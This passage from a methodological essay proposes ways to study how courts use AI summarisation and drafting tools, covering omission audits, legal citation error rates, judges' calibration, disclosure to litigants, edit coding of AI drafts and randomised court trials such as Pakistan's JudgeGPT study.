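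There is less evidence on legal summaries. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of AI risks in Korean judicial work, treats omission as a separate type of error. In one example, a summary reports that a contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, but leaves out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's rebuttal of it. The expert annotators rejected the summary, while a language model accepted it. A check for invented material would not have caught the omission, because every statement in the summary was true.

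The closest thing to an official audit comes from British asylum decisions, which are made by officials rather than judges. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises interview transcripts. According to the government figures in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists reviewed every summary before the pilot and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. Removing the faulty summaries protected applicants, but the pilot then couldn't show whether officials would have noticed the faults themselves. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against such uses of AI, points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the errors were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. A 9% error rate would be much more worrying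 if most of the errors affected applicants who spoke one language.

### Whether a missing fact changes the ruling

An omission does little harm if the judge finds the fact in the file anyway. To test whether judges do, the researcher can use the worker's age discrimination case and the supervisor's remark about "fresh blood". She adjusts the evidence until a panel of lawyers agrees that the employer should lose its motion for summary judgment if the remark is in evidence and win if it is not. One group of judges gets a complete summary, another the same summary without the remark, and a third no summary. All have the full file on screen, and the system records which documents they open. After they rule, they answer questions about several facts, including the remark. Invented results for 100 judges per group might look like this.

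| | Complete summary | Summary without the remark | File only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the supervisor's deposition | 38 | 41 | 88 |
| Knew of the remark after ruling | 93 | 27 | 71 |
| Wrongly granted the employer's motion | 30 | 54 | 36 |

The omission raises the number of wrong rulings from 30 to 54. In the middle group, 59 judges never opened the deposition, and another 14 opened it but missed the remark. The summary would therefore do harm mainly by discouraging judges from opening the file, and training them to read depositions more closely would help only a few.

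Compared with reading the file alone, a complete summary prevents 6 wrong rulings per 100 judges, and one that omits the decisive fact causes 18. In cases like this, the tool would do more harm than good if it omitted the decisive fact more than a quarter of the time, since the harm and benefit are equal at that rate (6 × 0.75 = 18 × 0.25). The omission audit can measure the actual rate if it counts decisive facts separately.

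We can't attribute to the remark the difference in rulings between the 27 judges who knew of it and the 73 who didn't, because judges who open files may be more careful in general.

The same experiment can test remedies. Rodriguez's chambers sensibly clicked on the links to the record where a summary "seemed a bit shallow", but a detailed summary can still omit the decisive fact. The researcher could give half the judges in each summary group a list of the documents that the summary doesn't cite, and count how many more of them open the deposition than in the other half. Afterwards she can show each judge how the missing remark affected the group's rulings. *First Impressions* suggests similar feedback, showing people the source that influenced them next to the one they said they preferred.

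The nearest published experiment is probably Nielsen (2025), in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. The study measured how well they identified text in a complaint and how they judged its quality. It varied whether the students had AI help. A missing-fact experiment would instead vary what that help leaves out, and nobody appears to have run one with judges.

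### Error rates of legal AI tools

Judges who can't check everything need to know where errors are likely. The most familiar figures are a poor guide because they come from tests of old tools. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, in which public chatbots gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about federal court cases. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites a study of commercial research tools by Magesh and colleagues, which found errors in about one query in six. That study appeared in a journal in 2025 but tested products from 2024.

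Papers even differ on what that figure measures. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes Magesh and colleagues as finding "fabricated citations" in 17% to 33% of responses. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors as "incorrect or misgrounded answers", a much broader category that includes real cases cited for points they don't support. A judge can detect a fabricated case in seconds, but has to read a real one to find out whether it supports the point.

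Newer models don't always produce fewer false citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) looked up every citation that a series of models produced in legal documents. About 25% of citations from the older GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, but the rate has risen again in later models. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so there is more to check. A court therefore can't assume that an update has made its tool safer, and should repeat its tests after each update.

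Error rates also vary with the type of source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the references to precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of those to statutes. OpenAI's o3 got 34.7% of all its references wrong when the prompt contained no examples, and error rates were lower when models received the relevant legal provisions. These were exam essays rather than answers from a court's research tool, but a judge who checked a few references to statutes and found them correct might easily trust the references to precedents too much.

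The reference database can also distort the result, as the title of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* implies. Suppose a tool invents 2% of its citations and the database lacks 10% of real decisions. An automatic check would then report 2% + (0.10 × 98%), or 11.8%, as invented. Researchers should look for apparently invented cases in a second source before counting them as invented.

Checking that a cited case exists does not show whether it supports the AI's claim. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a public defender described asking the AI in Westlaw and Lexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not say what the AI claimed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* proposes a stricter test of whether the source supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the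 relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. Lawyers have to read the sources to apply this test, so a court can probably check hundreds of answers this way rather than thousands.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that such errors will persist and tries to help lawyers spot omissions and unsupported claims. No one seems to have published an omission rate for a commercial tool that judges use.

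### Whether judges can predict the errors

To test what judges understand about a tool, the researcher can take 40 requests from the court's log, run them, and have lawyers grade each answer as sound or seriously faulty. Judges see the request and the answer, and estimate the probability that the answer is faulty. Their *Brier score* is the average of

(estimated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a faulty answer and 0 for a sound one. Lower scores are better.

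Suppose 10 of the 40 answers are faulty. A judge who puts the chance of a fault at 5% for every answer trusts the tool too much and scores 0.23. A judge who says 25% for every answer has the overall error rate exactly right but can't tell which answers to check, and she scores 0.19. A judge who says 60% for each faulty answer and 10% for each sound one scores 0.05. Only this third judge could direct her checking to the answers that need it.

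The researcher can then give a random half of the judges one page on the tool's measured weaknesses, such as its error rates for precedents and statutes, and test all the judges on new answers. If those who received the page score better than the rest, the court has a simple remedy. Many courts have not yet tried anything like this. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, Rodriguez calls courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI tools and training judges to use them.

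Judges can also trust a tool too little. Saxena reports that, according to Judge Campos, several San Diego judges gave up on AI after it gave them inaccurate information. They may have been right, or they may have abandoned a tool that makes mistakes in legal research but is reliable for putting events in order. A prediction test that includes both kinds of task would help show which is true.

### What the parties can find out

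In February 2026, a federal appeals court reversed Rodriguez's ruling against part of the Texas election law. Jones (2026) wrote the court's opinion in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. In a footnote to a sentence about "shoddy hypothetical analysis", Jones cites a newspaper interview in which Rodriguez discussed using AI in a Texas election case, and adds, "Whether it was this case is uncertain." Jones then warns against letting the public think federal judges outsource their judgment to AI.

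*Judging AI* makes clear that it was this case, though Rodriguez had asked for AI drafts only after ruling. The article may have appeared only weeks before the opinion, since Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) described it in December as still to come. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) objects that even the interview showed him using AI responsibly. The objection seems fair, but the footnote also shows how little an outsider can learn, since even an appeals court with the case record could not tell whether AI had played a part. *Judging AI* itself doesn't say when his chambers began using Merlin's ordinary search functions. Rodriguez has been unusually open, and a party before a less open judge would know much less.

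The rules on judges' use of AI can be secret. On 31 July 2025, the office that administers the US federal courts sent them interim guidance on AI. *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that a spokesperson refused to give FedScoop a copy, so the public knows the contents mainly from a letter to Senator Grassley. According to the letter, the guidance permits experiments, warns against delegating decisions to AI, and recommends that users check its output independently and consider whether to disclose their use. Litigants can't read the exact wording, so they can't tell whether a judge who didn't mention AI followed the recommendation on disclosure.

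The guidance had not been published by September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the judiciary's AI task force, expected further recommendations over the following year. Other court systems have been more open. Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025) reports that New York announced interim rules for judges and staff in October 2025. The English judiciary's position statement requires judges to review and approve every AI output they use, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Some other courts have unwritten policies that Sawicki likens to "don't ask, don't tell" in *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* (2026).

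Parties can't tell from published rules whether a judge used AI in their particular case. National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* describes a standing order in which Judge Sarah Smith explains how she uses AI, for example to edit her writing and summarise materials. Parties in her court know that she may have used an AI summary, but the order alone doesn't show whether she did.

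To measure this gap, the researcher compares logged use with disclosed use. Suppose the log shows that AI output reached the judge before the ruling in 400 cases, and the court told the parties in 24 of them, a disclosure rate of 6%. The researcher then asks the lawyers in all 400 cases, and in another 400 without logged use, whether they think the court used AI. If 15% say yes in the first group and 13% in the second, the lawyers are mostly guessing.

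The number of challenges is harder to interpret. If parties questioned the AI's contribution in only 2 of the 400 cases, the rest may have been satisfied with it or may not have known about it. To separate these explanations, the researcher can send the parties the AI summary before the ruling in a random half of cases and invite them to correct the court's understanding of the facts within a week. In the other half, the parties get the same invitation without the summary. A lawyer who doesn't know which group a case belongs to then judges whether each correction is accurate and important. If 14% of the cases with a summary bring a well-founded correction and only 3% of the others do, then the parties' usual silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

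This test needs a judge's consent and may delay rulings. It could also favour parties with good lawyers, who will find more mistakes in a week than a litigant without a lawyer, so the researcher should report each side's corrections separately. The test is most needed where people have the least help. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law site, found that asylum seekers don't see the AI output in their cases and apparently aren't told that officials will use AI.

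### The comparison with law clerks

Judges have a strong reply to calls for disclosure. The parties never see a law clerk's memo, even though it may omit the defendant's best evidence. They do get the judge's reasons and can appeal if those reasons are bad. If that is enough protection against a clerk's carelessness, it should also be enough against an AI tool's omissions.

Clerks may omit as much as the tool does, or more. Rodriguez found his intern's summary of curbside voting more focused than Merlin's and better suited to a draft opinion, but that is only one example. The omission audit can test whether clerks omit less if they summarise the same 20 files to the same length. If clerks miss 22% of the defendants' points and the tool misses 18%, a party has no more reason to demand the tool's summary than the clerk's.

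Clerks and a tool may miss the same share of points on average, but clerks in different chambers probably overlook different things, while the tool may repeat the same omission across a whole court. To test this, the researcher has several clerks summarise each file and runs the tool on it several times. Suppose the clerks and the tool each miss 18% of points. If the clerks' omissions are independent, two clerks will both miss a given point about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.18). If two runs of the tool both miss it 14% of the time, the tool is repeatedly missing the same points, and a second summary from it will catch few of them.

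The comparison also assumes that a judge can question a tool as she would question a clerk. A clerk who has read the file can say what she left out and why. A tool can search the file again, but the reason it gives for an omission may not be the real one. The researcher can let judges in the missing-fact experiment ask one follow-up question, such as "What is the best evidence for the worker?", and count how often the answer reveals the remark. The tool might do better than a clerk here, since it can go through 300 pages again in seconds.

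The argument is weakest on the parties' general knowledge of the help a judge gets. Lawyers know that judges have clerks and roughly what clerks do, and can write their briefs accordingly, but they often don't know whether a judge uses AI. An order like Smith's closes most of that gap without disclosing any memos. A court can go further and publish the name of each tool, the tasks it performs and its omission rates for each side, without revealing how a judge reached a decision.

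## Testing for workflow compression with drafts, edits and timestamps

A tool's omission rates don't measure how much work judges do once they have its output. To find out whether judges skip steps, a researcher has to separate clerical work, which only produces a document, from deliberation, in which a judge might change her mind.

### Judge Rodriguez's chronologies and drafts

Judge Rodriguez told Wu that AI gives him in moments a chronology that would take his clerks up to an hour. Most of that hour is probably clerical, but a clerk who builds a chronology by hand has to read the documents, and may come across the supervisor's "fresh blood" remark while looking for a date. Rodriguez says he does his own preparation, so in his chambers the tool may save that time without removing a close reading of the file. In chambers where the judge relied on the clerk's reading, the same tool could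 mean that nobody reads the file closely.

Rodriguez decides a case before he has AI draft the ruling, and he uses AI this way in areas of law he knows particularly well, so he is well placed to notice if the draft misstates the law. But a judge who receives a draft along with the worker's file knows a possible outcome before reading any depositions, and she may then read them only to check whether the draft is wrong.

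Deciding first doesn't remove the risk, because some judges change their minds while writing. A researcher can measure this by asking judges to record a provisional decision and comparing it with the signed one. If judges who write their own rulings change the outcome in 6% of cases, and judges who edit AI drafts do so in 2%, the drafts have prevented a change of mind in about 4 of every 100 cases. A study would need about 370 randomly assigned cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

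### Six measures and where to find them

A court that saves its drafts and logs its document system can calculate most of these measures without asking judges anything.

| Measure | Definition | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The sequence in which the judge first opened the briefs, held the hearing, recorded a provisional decision, first opened the draft and signed | System log, court calendar, and a one-line provisional decision that the judge types in |
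| Review time | Minutes between first opening the draft and signing in which the judge was scrolling or typing in the draft or the case file, leaving out pauses of more than five minutes | Document system log |
| Documents opened | The share of the file's key documents that the judge opened before signing, using a list that two lawyers made without seeing the draft | Electronic case file |
| Hearing questions | Questions the judge asked about disputed facts or law, per hour of hearing, with those the tool suggested counted separately | Transcript and system log |
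| Share of the draft kept | Words of the draft that survive in the signed ruling in unbroken runs of five or more, divided by all the words in the draft | Saved draft and signed ruling |
| Substantive edits | Changes to the outcome, a reason, a material fact or an authority | The same two texts, which lawyers compare |

The time between opening a draft and signing it is easy to confuse with the time spent reviewing it. A judge who opens a draft on Monday and signs it on Friday may have spent six minutes on it. The interval is more informative when it is short, because a judge who signs 20 minutes after first opening a draft can't have spent more than 20 minutes reviewing it.

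The logs also leave out some of the work, because some judges print the file and others have a clerk read it and report back. The researcher should count what the judge and everyone else in chambers opened, and ask a few judges to keep a diary for a week to see how much reading the logs missed. The logs can also overstate the work, because people may open documents without reading them.

A study should report both how much of the draft the judge kept and how much of the ruling came from the draft, because the two can differ. If a judge keeps 2,700 words of a 3,000-word draft and adds 3,300 of her own, she has kept 90% of the draft, but it makes up only 45% of her ruling.

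### Two judges who keep 90% of a draft

Suppose a tool writes a 1,000-word ruling in the worker's case. The first 900 words set out the facts, the history of the case and the legal standard, and the last 100 apply the standard and grant the employer's motion.

Judge Adams rewrites a 100-word paragraph of the facts for style, without changing its meaning. Judge Baker keeps the first 900 words and replaces the last 100, denying the motion because he has found the supervisor's remark in a deposition and thinks a jury should hear about it. Both judges kept 90% of the draft, but only Baker reversed its holding.

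The measure can also mislead in the other direction, because a judge who rephrases every sentence but keeps every reason would score close to zero and look very independent. Rules that require editing have the same weakness. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that judges in the Los Angeles pilot must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Adams's new paragraph would presumably count as an edit under that rule, so compliance is weak evidence that a judge has thought about the case.

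To measure influence on the decision, lawyers can compare the draft with the signed ruling and give each edit a code.

| Code | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wording only | The judge shortens a sentence |
| 1 | A fact or authority, but no reason | The judge replaces a citation that doesn't support the point |
| 2 | A reason for the decision | The judge drops one of two grounds for granting the motion |
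| 3 | The outcome | The judge denies the motion, or sends one claim to trial |

Each ruling then gets the highest code among its edits, which is 0 for Adams and 3 for Baker. An edit's code doesn't depend on its length, so inserting the word "not" can be a 3 and adding 500 words of background can be a 0.

The coders should see the two versions in random order without knowing which is the draft, because a lawyer who expects judges to improve drafts may see improvements that aren't there. Two lawyers should code each ruling, and the researcher should report how far their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose they agree on whether the change was substantive for 90% of edits, and each calls 80% of edits mere wording. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The usual correction, *Cohen's kappa*, gives (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

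### Hard cases that start to look like easy ones

A single quick signature is weak evidence of compression, since some cases are simple. If deliberation were being compressed, judges would spend less time and take fewer steps across many cases, hard ones as well as easy ones, and cases would differ less in both measures. The invented figures below compare a tool that only saves clerical work with one that compresses deliberation.

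| | Before the tool | Clerical saving | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on an easy case | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Hours on a hard case | 10 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Key documents opened in an easy case | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Key documents opened in a hard case | 15 | 15 | 4 |

The clerical saving takes half an hour off every case, so a hard case still needs eight hours more than an easy one. Under compression, the gap falls to one hour. A smaller gap alone doesn't prove compression, because a tool that made every task twice as fast would also halve the gap, cutting the hours from 2 and 10 to 1 and 5. Judges would still open every document and spend five times as long on hard cases. The researcher should therefore look at the ratio of time spent on hard and easy cases and the steps judges take, as well as the hours.

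The researcher has to decide which cases are hard without using anything the tool could affect. She could use the number of claims and the pages of evidence, or ratings by lawyers who haven't seen the draft. The length of the ruling wouldn't work, because a tool can write ten pages about a simple case.

Time per case can also fall because the cases are easier. Judges may use the tool mainly for routine motions, and the Los Angeles pilot covers only certain civil motions. Comparing cases of similar difficulty helps, but randomly choosing which cases get a draft early is safer.

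Judges may also be making fewer edits because the drafts have improved. To test this, lawyers can list the serious errors in a sample of drafts and count how many the judges corrected. Suppose they find 50 errors in 100 of last year's drafts and judges corrected 40, while 100 of this year's drafts contain 10 errors and judges corrected 8. Corrections fell by 80%, but judges caught four in five errors in both years. If they had caught only 3 of this year's 10, they would probably be reviewing drafts less carefully, even though fewer errors would remain in the rulings (7, down from 10).

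Judges may also have moved the time to other work. In the Pakistani trial, judges worked the same hours with AI, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, so any time they saved on one task presumably went to another. A judge who saves 20 minutes on each routine order and spends them on her hardest trial is deliberating more on that trial. A researcher who tracks only the cases with AI drafts would count those 20 minutes as lost deliberation, and so needs the hours for the judge's whole caseload.

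### Judges with too many appeals

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) provides older evidence of what can happen when judges have less time for each case. It examines a surge of immigration appeals that reached the federal appeals courts for the Second and Ninth Circuits from 2002. The Attorney General had ordered the immigration agency to speed up deportation cases, and the two courts' caseloads rose by more than 40%. Caseloads in other circuits rose much less.

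Huang excluded the immigration appeals and studied civil appeals, which were unrelated to the surge. Before the surge, the Second Circuit set aside or changed at least part of the trial court's decision in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about 4 percentage points, while the rate in the other circuits stayed roughly flat. If the surge caused the whole drop, about 40 of every 1,000 civil appellants in these two courts lost appeals they would otherwise have won at least in part.

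An earlier staffing crisis supports this reading. By 1998, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen seats were empty. Reversals fell, then recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents. Huang also found that reversals fell during the later surge even when he excluded litigants without lawyers and cases involving the federal government.

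Reading individual opinions would not have revealed this change, because a court can cite the same standard of review while applying it less strictly. Huang couldn't determine how the change happened. Judges may have relied more on staff or received less information about each case, but his data didn't identify individual judges. Logs of the steps judges took would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Huang suggests that a court without time for a thorough review may be right to trust the trial judge more.

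The finding needs some caution. In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) reproduced Huang's estimates with the original data but not with opinions from CourtListener, a public database. Howell attributes the failure to the database's mix of published and unpublished opinions, which varies between courts. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, so a change in the mix can look like a change in the reversal rate. Howell also tested whether extra judges lead to more reversals, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Each added seat was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.3, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

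If overloaded judges were already skipping steps, a tool that takes over clerical work could give them time to deliberate again. A researcher who finds that judges review each draft for 12 minutes therefore needs to know whether they used to spend 40 minutes or 8 on a clerk's draft. She should also record the caseload, because a surge in filings in the year a court adopts a tool could shorten review even if the tool had no effect.

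### Orders that the parties wrote

Courts have also long signed texts that one of the parties drafted. *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, by Steiker, Marcus and Posel, examines prisoners' challenges to death sentences in Harris County, Texas, since 1995. Both sides must submit proposed findings of fact, and the paper compares the prosecutors' versions with those the judges signed, where possible.

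According to Techdirt's *In Harris County, Texas, The Death Penalty Is Applied* (2018), judges adopted all of the prosecutors' findings word for word in 183 of 191 sets, and in 167 of those they left even the heading unchanged. They adopted 20,261 findings verbatim. Clarke's *Texas Courts Rubber Stamp Post-Conviction Fact Findings in Death Penalty Cases* gives the total as 21,275. The remaining 1,014 must have come from the other eight sets, an average of about 127 per set, compared with about 111 findings per set overall. Judges seem to have accepted or rejected each document as a whole and almost never corrected it line by line.

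A judge can agree with a well-prepared prosecutor, so word-for-word adoption doesn't prove that she failed to think. But Steiker and colleagues report that some cases had more than a hundred contested factual issues, and it is much harder to believe that one side was right on all of them. They also looked at how soon judges signed after the prosecutors filed, and at uncorrected drafting mistakes. In an Alabama case that the Death Penalty Information Center describes, state courts adopted an 89-page order one business day after receiving it, with the word "proposed" still in the title. A judge who spent eight hours on the order alone would have had about five minutes per page to read it and check the record.

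The Harris County study had no group of similar cases in which judges wrote their own findings, so it can't show how many outcomes would have been different. Unlike a prosecutor's draft, an AI draft doesn't come from someone trying to win the case, so judges might scrutinise it less, though they may also have less reason to be suspicious of it.

In *Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, a court commissioner signed a lawyer's draft ruling that cited two invented cases. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the appeals court's opinion of March 2026. Torres wanted shared custody of Kyra after his domestic partnership with Munoz ended. Munoz filed a declaration citing a case called *Twigg*, which doesn't exist. After a hearing, the commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, made no visitation order and told Torres's lawyer to write up the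 ruling. The lawyer's draft cited *Twigg* and another invented case, *Teegarden*.

The appeals court held that relying on invented cases was an abuse of discretion. It affirmed the order anyway, because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and hadn't objected to the citations. It fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 for citing the same cases on appeal, one of which AI had apparently generated. Saxena reports that Judge Campos of San Diego described the case as a reprimand. Campos also said that it made signing an order that cites invented cases grounds for discipline. But the appeals court didn't discipline any judge or mention judicial discipline in its opinion. It did say that courts must verify the citations in orders that lawyers submit, even when court staff haven't used AI themselves.

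The commissioner ruled before anyone drafted the order, the same sequence that Rodriguez follows. The appeals court still couldn't tell how much the invented cases had mattered, and said only that they "may have influenced" the weight the commissioner gave to the parties' well-being. Nobody had transcribed the hearing. The opinion traces *Twigg* to a declaration that the commissioner could have read beforehand, but the only appearance of *Teegarden* it mentions before the order is in a letter to Torres's lawyer. The commissioner may have relied on both cases, or the lawyer may have added one while drafting. Two lines of reasons recorded at the hearing would probably have settled the question.

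A log would have been more useful in *H.C. v. Contreras*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in May 2026. The trial court's ruling cited a nonexistent case from one side's brief, although the other side's lawyer had already pointed out that the case didn't exist. The log could have shown whether the judge opened that objection before signing.

### What pilots have measured so far

Companies that sell court tools promise that judges will use the time saved to deliberate. Thomson Reuters' *New judicial workflows for a growing docket* advertises drafting tools that let chambers "devote more time to judicial analysis and decision-making". To support that claim, a company would have to show that drafting takes less time and that judges spend the saved time on analysis. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge in Florida, told Wu that starting from a draft "always reduces the time", and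 that preliminary results in his court were very positive. He has no product to sell, but his statement is still an impression, and it doesn't cover how judges used the saved time.

The Superior Court of Québec has published its own evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), which covers 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the bench, in three groups that took part in staggered phases. Staggering is a good design if some groups start later than others, because the court can compare, over the same weeks, judges who have the tools with judges who are still waiting for them. But each group had only about seven judges, and volunteers may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

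The Québec tools also did mostly clerical work. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results* describes nine specialised assistants that ran for 98 days and helped judges with tasks such as revising and translating text, finding statutory provisions and correcting citations. The court did not allow them to draft judgments or interpret the law. The pilot can therefore measure time saved on preparation, but it can't show how receiving a draft ruling affects deliberation.

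*AI and Judicial Productivity*, a pilot study in Fortaleza, Brazil, has a similar limit. It tests a tool that groups similar rulings so that clerks can process cases in batches, and it measures the clerks' daily output. Doubling that output may save the court a lot of money without affecting any judge's reasoning. No independent study appears to have timed judges' reading, deciding and editing with and without AI drafts.

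The Los Angeles pilot could provide such evidence, because its tool does draft rulings. It began in February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026), and KFI AM 640 puts its cost at just over $300,000. If an hour of a research attorney's time costs the court $100, the tool has to save about 3,000 hours to pay for itself. If an evaluation counted only hours saved, an hour of skipped reading would count as much as an hour of saved typing, and the tool would look better the more it compressed deliberation.

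## Randomised trials in working courts

The Los Angeles court could learn more from its pilot by drawing lots to decide which judges get the tool first. Judges who ask for an AI tool may be busier or keener on new software than their colleagues, and may have ruled differently all along. If the groups are large enough, a lottery will give them about the same mix of ages, caseloads and habits, including habits nobody thought to measure. A difference in their rulings too large to be luck must then come from the tool, or from something that came with it, such as training.

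### Courts, judges or cases

A researcher can randomise cases, judges or whole courts.

| Unit | What the lottery decides | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | In which of her cases a judge sees the AI output | The same judge decides both kinds of case, so differences between judges matter less | She learns from the output and applies the lesson in cases without it |
| Judges | Who gets an account | Suits an assistant that a judge uses all day | Colleagues share answers, or control judges use a public chatbot |
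| Courts | Which courts get the tool | Sharing within a court no longer blurs the comparison | A trial needs many courts, because a few can differ greatly by luck |

*Spillover* occurs when AI output given to one judge, or in one case, affects decisions elsewhere. Suppose a drafting tool raises judges' grant rate for summary judgment motions by 10 percentage points. If control judges in the same building borrow the tool's standard paragraphs and this raises their rate by 4 points, comparing the two groups will show an effect of only 6 points.

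Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Court staff might notice that judges with the tool finish sooner and start sending them more of the easy cases. Those judges would then resolve more cases and their colleagues fewer, so the treated judges would look more productive even though the court's total output hadn't changed.

A researcher with enough courts can measure spillover by randomising twice. They first choose at random which courts get accounts for half their judges and which get none, then choose at random which judges in the courts with accounts receive them. If judges without accounts rule differently in the two groups of courts, the tool is affecting people who don't have it.

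### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The Pakistani trial randomised judges. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, to build an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. JudgeGPT searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, gives the model the ten best-matching passages, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The trial had three arms and covered 1,559 judges in 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

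| Arm | Judges | Extra logins per judge, compared with no access | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and a course on using it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's citations. The control group also took a course, which was a good decision because otherwise the trial could not have separated the effect of the tool from the effect of spending several weeks with enthusiastic instructors.

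In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the result and wanted the text written or edited. In another fifth, the judge asked for something close to the decision itself, such as whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail. Compared with the general course, the targeted course shifted use towards editing and summarising and away from open legal questions, where invented answers are more likely.

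Many control judges also used AI. About 55% of those who answered the later survey said they used it in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and the detector Pangram classified about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-written. The trial therefore compares judges who had an official tool with judges who often had a public one. It can't show how either group would have ruled without AI.

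### How the lottery changed

Researchers often register a trial's design publicly before they have results, so that readers can see any later changes. In their May 2024 registry entry, Mehmood and colleagues described a staged trial in which half the judges would take the course in early 2024 and the other half about eight months later. A lottery in February had put 487 judges in the first group and 492 in the second. The entry also reported a second lottery in April among the 492 waiting judges and 205 newcomers.

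Mehmood and colleagues do not mention the April draw in their design document of October 2024. They keep the 492 judges in one group and schedule them for the course in September. By then, another 580 judges had asked to join, and a new lottery divided only these 580 among the three arms, in groups of 218, 180 and 182.

The other 979 judges therefore could not have been assigned to the final control group, but the main survey results still compare all 1,197 judges who took the targeted course with the 182 controls. Early volunteers differed from the newcomers in some ways. For example, they rated their ability in legal research at 6.7 out of 10, against 6.2 in the control group.

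This matters for the finding that the tool and targeted course raised frequent AI use by 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues count only the 218 newcomers in the targeted arm, the estimate falls to about 8 points, with a margin of error of 13. This is the only comparison in which the lottery could have assigned every judge to any of the three arms, and its result is compatible with no effect. The login figures don't have this problem, because control judges had no accounts.

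The outcomes changed as well. The 2024 entry lists the number of cases resolved as a secondary outcome, to be used if the data became available, but it became a headline result. The entry also specified random samples of judgments from before and after the course, but the judges instead submitted opinions themselves as part of the course. Neither change is necessarily suspicious, and the paper has an appendix on its departures from the plan, but judges may have chosen to submit their better work.

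### Where the 6.3% comes from

The paper's best-known result is a 6.3% rise in cases resolved, but the trial has no figure comparing the output of judges with and without JudgeGPT. Pakistan's courts record resolved cases by district, not by judge, and the available records end in December 2024, before the control group and the group with the general course had started. The trial therefore can't show whether access to JudgeGPT with only general training increases output.

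Mehmood and colleagues instead compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the targeted arm in March 2024. They used difference-in-differences to test whether resolved cases rose more in districts with a larger share. The estimate implies that a district where every judge was treated would resolve 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges were treated, which implies 1,848 more cases (0.20 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 resolved cases.

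This comparison is only partly random. A district's share depends on how many of its judges the lottery drew for the first group, which was random, and on how many had signed up, which was not. Courts with many volunteers may have been improving anyway. The researchers found little sign of such a trend before 2024, and they adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies. A stronger test would compare districts where the same proportion of judges had signed up. If 8 of 20 judges volunteered in each of two districts, and the lottery picked 6 in one and 2 in the other, the difference in the districts' shares would be due to chance.

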